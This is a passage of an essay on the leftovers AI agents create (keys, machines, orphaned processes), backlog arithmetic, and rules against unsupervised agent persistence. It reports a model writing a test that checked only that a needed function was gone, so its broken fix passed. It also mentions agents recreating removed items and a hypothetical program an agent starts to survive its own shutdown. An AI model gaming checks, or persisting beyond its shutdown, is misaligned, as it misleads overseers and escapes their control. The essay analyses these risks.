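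Named owners leave too. If Ruth owns 40 agents and resigns, all 40 are orphaned unless someone reassigns them. The company can automatically pass them to her manager, which keeps useful agents running. But the manager may never have heard of most of them and may approve them all without checking. The company could instead suspend the agents until someone accepts them. This would be a scream test, which can miss agents that are needed only once a year. A sensible compromise is to pass the agents to the manager and suspend any the manager hasn't confirmed within, say, 30 days.

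Both arrangements depend on the personnel records. Any agents belonging to the IRS employees on paid leave, for example, would have appeared to have a current owner for months. So would agents whose owner had left but still had a disabled account in the directory, if the system checked owners the way Microsoft's script for orphaned flows does.

Naming an owner for the agent doesn't assign an owner to the things it creates. If the agent works through a shared account, the new machine carries that account's name, and the link to Ruth is lost. The company would have to make the agent label each thing at creation with its owner, task and end date, and have the cloud provider reject anything unlabeled. Even then, whoever removes the items has to check that they have the right list. Alexey Grigorev's agent had an exact record of what to delete, but that record listed the parts of his live course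 platform.

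## What the record predicts for cleanup after AI agents

Labels and named owners make a single agent's leftovers easier to find. The number of leftovers an organization has depends on how fast its agents create things, what share the cleanup misses, and how long the missed ones last.

### How a backlog grows and settles

Let c be the number of items, such as logins, keys and machines, that people or agents create each year and that somebody will eventually have to remove. Let m be the miss rate, and d the share of the backlog that staff find and remove each year. Each year c × m items join the backlog, and d times the backlog leaves it. The backlog stops growing when these two amounts are equal, which happens at

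backlog = c × m / d

The inputs in this example are assumptions. If a firm has 1,000 departures a year and each leaves 10 items, c is 10,000 items a year. If the normal process misses 10% of those items and staff later clear 20% of the backlog each year, the backlog settles at 5,000 items (10,000 × 0.10 / 0.20). A missed item lasts five years on average (1 / 0.20).

Suppose the firm's AI agents do 1,000 tasks a day and create two items per task, or 730,000 items a year. Even if cleanup misses 1% of these, a tenth of the miss rate for people, the backlog settles at 36,500. The backlog after t years is (c × m / d) × (1 − e^(−d × t)), so it takes many years to get close to that figure but passes 5,000 in about nine months and 6,600 within the first year.

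| Assumed case | Items created a year | Miss rate | How long a missed item lasts | Backlog settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 departures a year, 10 items each | 10,000 | 10% | 5 years on average | 5,000 |
| 1,000 agent tasks a day, 2 items each | 730,000 | 1% | 5 years on average | 36,500 |
| The same tasks, better cleanup | 730,000 | 0.14% | 5 years on average | About 5,000 |
| The same tasks, with expiry | 730,000 | 1% | 7 days | 140 |
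| 30,000 agent tasks a day, 2 items each | 21.9 million | 1% | 5 years on average | About 1.1 million |
| 30,000 agent tasks a day, with expiry | 21.9 million | 1% | 7 days | 4,200 |

To hold the agents' backlog at 5,000 through better cleanup alone, the firm would have to miss no more than about one item in 730. Limiting how long missed items last would shrink the backlog much further. The cleanup misses 20 items a day, so if each expired after seven days, only about 140 would exist at any time.

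The last two rows are based on the number of agents running at Anthropic. In September, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August 2026 on the internal platform the company uses most. That figure is a count of running agents, not leftovers. It doesn't show how many tasks they finished, so the table assumes that each agent finishes one a day.

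The model probably overstates how well cleanup works. The federal audits suggest that the miss rate for departing staff is closer to one in seven than one in ten. A half-life of 5.4 years for leaked keys implies that d, the share of the backlog cleared each year, is only about 13%, which would raise the agents' backlog from 36,500 to about 57,000. A constant d also assumes that staff remove more items as the backlog grows. To clear a fifth of 36,500 items, they must remove 7,300 a year. If they can manage only the 1,000 a year that departing staff required, the backlog grows by 6,300 a year indefinitely.

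The model also counts an empty storage bucket and an administrator's key as one item each, so a smaller backlog isn't always safer.

### Four predictions and how to test them

Cleanup that starts only when a task formally ends will miss tasks that somebody pauses or drops. The closest precedent is the IRS staff on paid leave, who kept their network access because personnel records still showed them as employees. Agents don't have personnel records. Virtualization Review's *Amid Rise of AI Agents, Advice for Dealing with 'Non-Human Identities'* (2026) notes that software needs access to systems but doesn't follow the business processes that employers use to manage people. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should end an agent's access, including task completion, workflow cancellation and a change of model. A user who stops replying to the agent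 triggers none of these events. The same paper proposes four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. A paused task would fit "suspended", but a person or program still has to notice the pause.

An organization could test this prediction by comparing finished tasks with tasks nobody had touched for 60 days. If its cleanup missed about the same share of items from both, the prediction would be wrong.

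Keys will also keep working after the agents that used them are gone, as they do after employees leave. Writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, Tuhin Banerjee of Saviynt, an identity software company, gives the example of the Internet Archive, where credentials for the customer support system sat unused for nearly two years before someone exploited them. With agents, cancelling a token may not stop everything the agent used it to start. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes in detail how an agent may already have used the token to create a second one, or to start a job that never checks the first one again. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that an agent may also keep its registration and its trusted connections to other systems after an administrator revokes its access. Someone therefore still has to delete the agent's identity.

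The test is to record, for every key that agents received or created in one month, when the agent stopped and when the key stopped working. The prediction would fail if nearly all the keys stopped working within a day of their agents stopping. It will fail on any platform that gives agents only short-lived keys and prevents them from creating others. Banerjee writes that some credentials in modern cloud systems exist for only seconds or minutes.

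Items that might still be needed will be left running, because whoever removes one takes the blame if somebody needed it. The 15% of Microsoft's machines that turned out to be unused had been kept at least partly for this kind of reason. Tests on code suggest that AI agents will delete less readily than people, even though they have no job to lose. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' repairs to software with those of the original developers and found that the models consistently deleted less. In 29% of the repairs that passed the tests, the model kept code that the developer had removed and added a condition to bypass it. Some of those repairs may be good, since the developer's solution wasn't the only possible one.

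Evidence against this prediction would be a record showing that, within a month, administrators or agents switched off most of the items whose use nobody could establish. Hugging Face's rebuilding of doubtful systems doesn't count because it followed a break-in, and the prediction concerns leftovers where nothing has gone wrong yet.

A written duty to clean up won't bring compliance on its own. The Department of Homeland Security had such a rule and was audited repeatedly, but it revoked about half of departed workers' identity cards late or possibly not at all. Many organizations have yet to write a rule for agents. In Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), 78% of organizations lacked policies for creating AI identities. *AI Debris* (2026), which proposes a procedure for retiring AI systems, warns of "paper compliance",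 meaning governance that looks strong in documents but does little in practice.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts about AI agents, some of them research papers. Two clearly described recovery or rollback, and 38 partly described it. Many mentioned rollback without specifying which effects it could undo. The systems may have controls that their makers didn't publish, so these counts don't measure how many can recover from mistakes.

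The prediction would be wrong if organizations that adopted a written rule and changed nothing else halved their measured miss rate and kept it that low for two years. Testing this would require measuring the rate before the rule took effect, which few organizations do.

### Why agents may be easier to clean up after

Ruth's company had to search for what she left behind because nobody had recorded what she made. Agents needn't cause that problem, because they act by calling tools, and the software that passes on those calls can label each new item automatically. Anthropic already screens every action of the agents on its main internal platform before it runs, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The system handled more than a billion decisions in August. Having it also record which actions create something would be a modest addition.

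Labels can make removal exact. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing tests of coding agents, includes instructions for cleaning up after each trial. The trials run in containers, which are sealed packages of software that behave like small separate machines. Each container is created with a label that names the task and the trial. When the trial ends, one command removes every container with that label and leaves the user's other containers alone, so nobody has to guess from activity readings whether a container is idle. The instructions also protect the written reports and any base image that the next trial may need.

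In *MemMux* (2026), Sumanyu Muku tested this kind of tracking with a program that launches coding agents on one computer and monitors every process (running program) they start. Muku ran up to ten simulated agents, each with a child process, and then stopped them. Without a supervising program, half the processes survived, leaving ten orphans that used 303 megabytes of memory. With MemMux, none survived. The common terminal program tmux did just as well, so this part of the problem doesn't need new technology.

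MemMux stops an agent's child processes while the agent is still running, because once the agent exits, the operating system assigns them a new parent and the record of where they came from is lost. Employers have the same reason to ask departing staff about their scheduled jobs before their last day.

MemMux also found all ten processes that Muku had set up to escape from their agents, which tmux couldn't do. But it checks only once a second, so it can miss a process that escapes before the first check. Muku tested his own tool, mostly on simulated agents, and these results come from two trials. The processes were also all on one computer, which makes them much easier to trace than keys and storage at several companies.

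End dates suit agents better than they suit people. Finance may want Ruth's report for years, whereas a machine that an agent rents to test a program usually needs to last only as long as the test. If the task takes longer than expected, the agent can request more time, every day if necessary. Cloudflare's temporary accounts already have end dates. A program can also follow the same closing routine every time. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes one that cancels unfinished requests, revokes tokens, closes sessions and writes a final record. If a request can't be cancelled, the system records what somebody must do about it.

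A miss rate of 0.14% is therefore more realistic than it sounds. Cloudflare came close after the Okta theft, missing at most about 0.2%, even though it had to track down old credentials. A company starting now could label every agent's credentials from the first day.

Agents can also do the cleanup, including the dull work of tracing what happened, which an AI model did at Hugging Face. An agent could read every cron table on 200 machines each night and search the company's code for the name of each unused bucket.

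Tests on code show how far such an agent can be trusted with decisions. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) restored code that developers had deleted from 34 open-source projects, choosing cases where the old code made tests fail. They then asked seven AI models to remove the restored code. The best, GPT-6 Astra, fully solved 23% of the 200 tasks, though it deleted an average of 76% of the lines it should have.

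All seven models also broke things that had worked. Only 113 of the tasks had tests that could reveal such damage. The seven models' 791 runs on those tasks caused damage in 115 cases, or about 15%. One model, Kimi K3, deleted a function that the program still needed, then wrote a test that checked only whether the function was gone, and the test passed. An agent that cleans up a company's cloud could make the same mistake if its final check confirms the removal but doesn't test the service that people rely on.

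Some of this looks fixable. On a smaller set of 40 tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that three models deleted 28 to 37 percentage points less of the old code when asked only to repair the program than when also asked to clean up. A company can add a cleanup instruction to every task at almost no cost. Training may help too. Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,800 examples of deletion to the training of a small model, and its tendency to keep unwanted code fell by 13.9 percentage points. They tested only one model size.

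More importantly, these tasks required the models to work out from the code what nobody needed. An agent that removes everything with a finished task's label doesn't have to make that judgment, only to have the right label. Even a simple list can be wrong, though, as Atlassian's deletion of 883 customer sites shows.

### Why agents may be harder to clean up after

Labels and dates work best for tasks that end. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts agents with two older kinds of program. A batch job, like Ruth's nightly report, runs until it finishes. A service, like a website, waits for requests and answers them. An agent may work for an hour, sit idle for a week and start again when something happens. People are reluctant to shut it down because of the context it has accumulated. An end date for such an agent will either come too late to matter much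 or interrupt work that somebody wants.

Creating things is also getting easier, and GitHub's figures give a rough idea of how quickly output is growing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, programmers and their tools saved about a billion sets of code changes there in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is about 14 times the average weekly rate in 2025. These are changes to code, not leftovers, and people made many of them. But if a company's agents create machines and keys 14 times as fast while m and d stay the same, its backlog settles at 14 times its former size.

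Many of the new items will be in systems that the company doesn't control. Zhu and Wang give an example in which an agent places a message in another company's queue to complete a reservation. The agent's owner then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees that its program has stopped. But the other company has already accepted the message and can still complete the reservation. In a small test of their own software, Zhu and Wang found that stopping the task or withdrawing its authority at the source did not stop work the agent had already scheduled unless the receiving system also refused it.

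If an outside service offers no way to look up, block or expire an agent's work, it can't provide evidence that nothing remains. Even a few items left in such places can make up most of the backlog. If 5% of the missed items in the example are in places where nobody enforces the seven-day limit, one is added to the backlog each day. With 20% of these removed each year, their number levels off at 1,825. The other 95% of missed items amount to about 133.

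Agents that start other agents also increase c. If each agent starts r others on average, and each of those does the same, the total number of agents is 1 / (1 − r) times the original number when r is below 1. The total is twice the original at r = 0.5 and ten times the original at r = 0.9. At r = 1 or more, it grows without limit. If each new agent leaves as much behind as the original ones, the backlog grows in the same proportion.

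Canceling an agent and all the agents below it is harder than canceling one agent. Suppose Ruth's agent starts a second agent, which a colleague in marketing also authorizes for her own work. If an administrator cancels everything below Ruth's agent, marketing loses an agent it still needs. *VERA* (2026) warns about this error and the opposite one, in which cancellation stops at the edge of one organization and misses agents further down the chain in another. It proposes a record of who authorized whom, so that the system cancels only agents with no other valid authorization.

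Contracts might help with cleanup across organizations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes agreements under which revoking an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. Such an agreement could settle who is responsible for what a sub-agent does afterwards, but it won't stop a job at a company that never checks whether the credential is still valid.

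Agents may also rebuild what somebody removes, as OpenAI's agents did with their message board within days. If agents recreate half of what staff remove, the model's effective removal rate, d, falls from 20% to 10% a year and the backlog doubles to 73,000. Staff would also be removing more than before, so their removal totals would look better despite the larger backlog.

Expiry also can't prevent misuse before the end date. Banerjee writes in his article for the Cloud Security Alliance that in a 2026 attack on users of the security tool Trivy, intruders stole credentials from machines that build software and reused them within minutes.

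The hopeful case is more convincing for things an agent makes on a platform that labels them and enforces end dates, and the gloomy case for everything else. Which one fits a given company will depend mainly on the share of its agents' creations that end up outside such a platform, and nobody has published that figure.

### What this means for a ban on unsupervised persistence

Judging by this record, companies would break a literal ban on unsupervised AI agents every day by accident. Such a ban would mean that no agent may keep running or keep its access when nobody oversees it. Some people may want this rule because an agent that can keep running unobserved is harder to correct or shut down.

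In the example with 1,000 tasks a day, cleanup misses 20 items a day. Even at the much better miss rate of 0.14%, it would still miss nearly three a day. To have no more than one accidental breach a year, the firm could miss no more than one item in 730,000. No miss rate in the record of cleaning up after people is close to that low.

A narrower rule would be easier to obey. Perhaps it should count only scheduled jobs and background programs that can start or continue an agent, and leave out things like idle storage buckets. If one missed item in 100 is one of these jobs or programs, the firm would break the rule about every five days. A company with 30,000 tasks a day would still break it six times a day.

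Supervision also needs a definition. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and that about 50 go to a person. All the agents on that platform are supervised if automatic monitoring counts, but almost none are if a person has to be watching at the time.

A ban that everyone breaks causes problems beyond the paperwork. Inspectors who find thousands of accidental leftovers will struggle to pick out the one program that an agent started to keep itself running after its shutdown. Companies also have a reason not to look for leftovers if each one they find is evidence of an offence. Regulators of North American power companies reduce this problem by counting self-reporting in a company's favour.

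Supporters of a strict rule can reasonably reply that companies rarely build expiry into their systems voluntarily, because doing so costs money now and a forgotten key does no harm until somebody misuses it. Imposed limits on how long web certificates last made automatic renewal a practical necessity, and a ban on persistence could have a similar effect. No company can get its miss rate down to one in 730,000 by reminding people to clean up, so the only practical way to comply would be to make everything an agent creates expire.

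This reply is right about the incentive, but browsers enforce the certificate limits automatically. The Department of Homeland Security's requirement to remove access "immediately" was just as strict, but it had no automatic enforcement.

A literal ban would also treat very different companies alike. A company with 140 leftovers that will all expire within a week would be in breach, and so would one with 36,500 that last for years. The first company would get little credit for making its leftovers expire, which weakens the incentive that is supposed to justify the rule.

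A better rule would require an end date on every agent and on everything it creates that can act or give access. The platform would have to enforce the date, and only a named person could renew it. An item that had no end date or renewed itself would breach the rule, but a leftover that expired on time would not. An inspector could check compliance by sampling items and reading their dates, without having to establish who was watching an agent at a particular time.

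Outside services that don't support end dates would need separate treatment. Zhu and Wang label a shutdown "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and they never change that to a success merely because time has passed. A rule could likewise require a company whose agent had used such a service to keep the case open, with a person's name on it, until the company could show that nothing remained.
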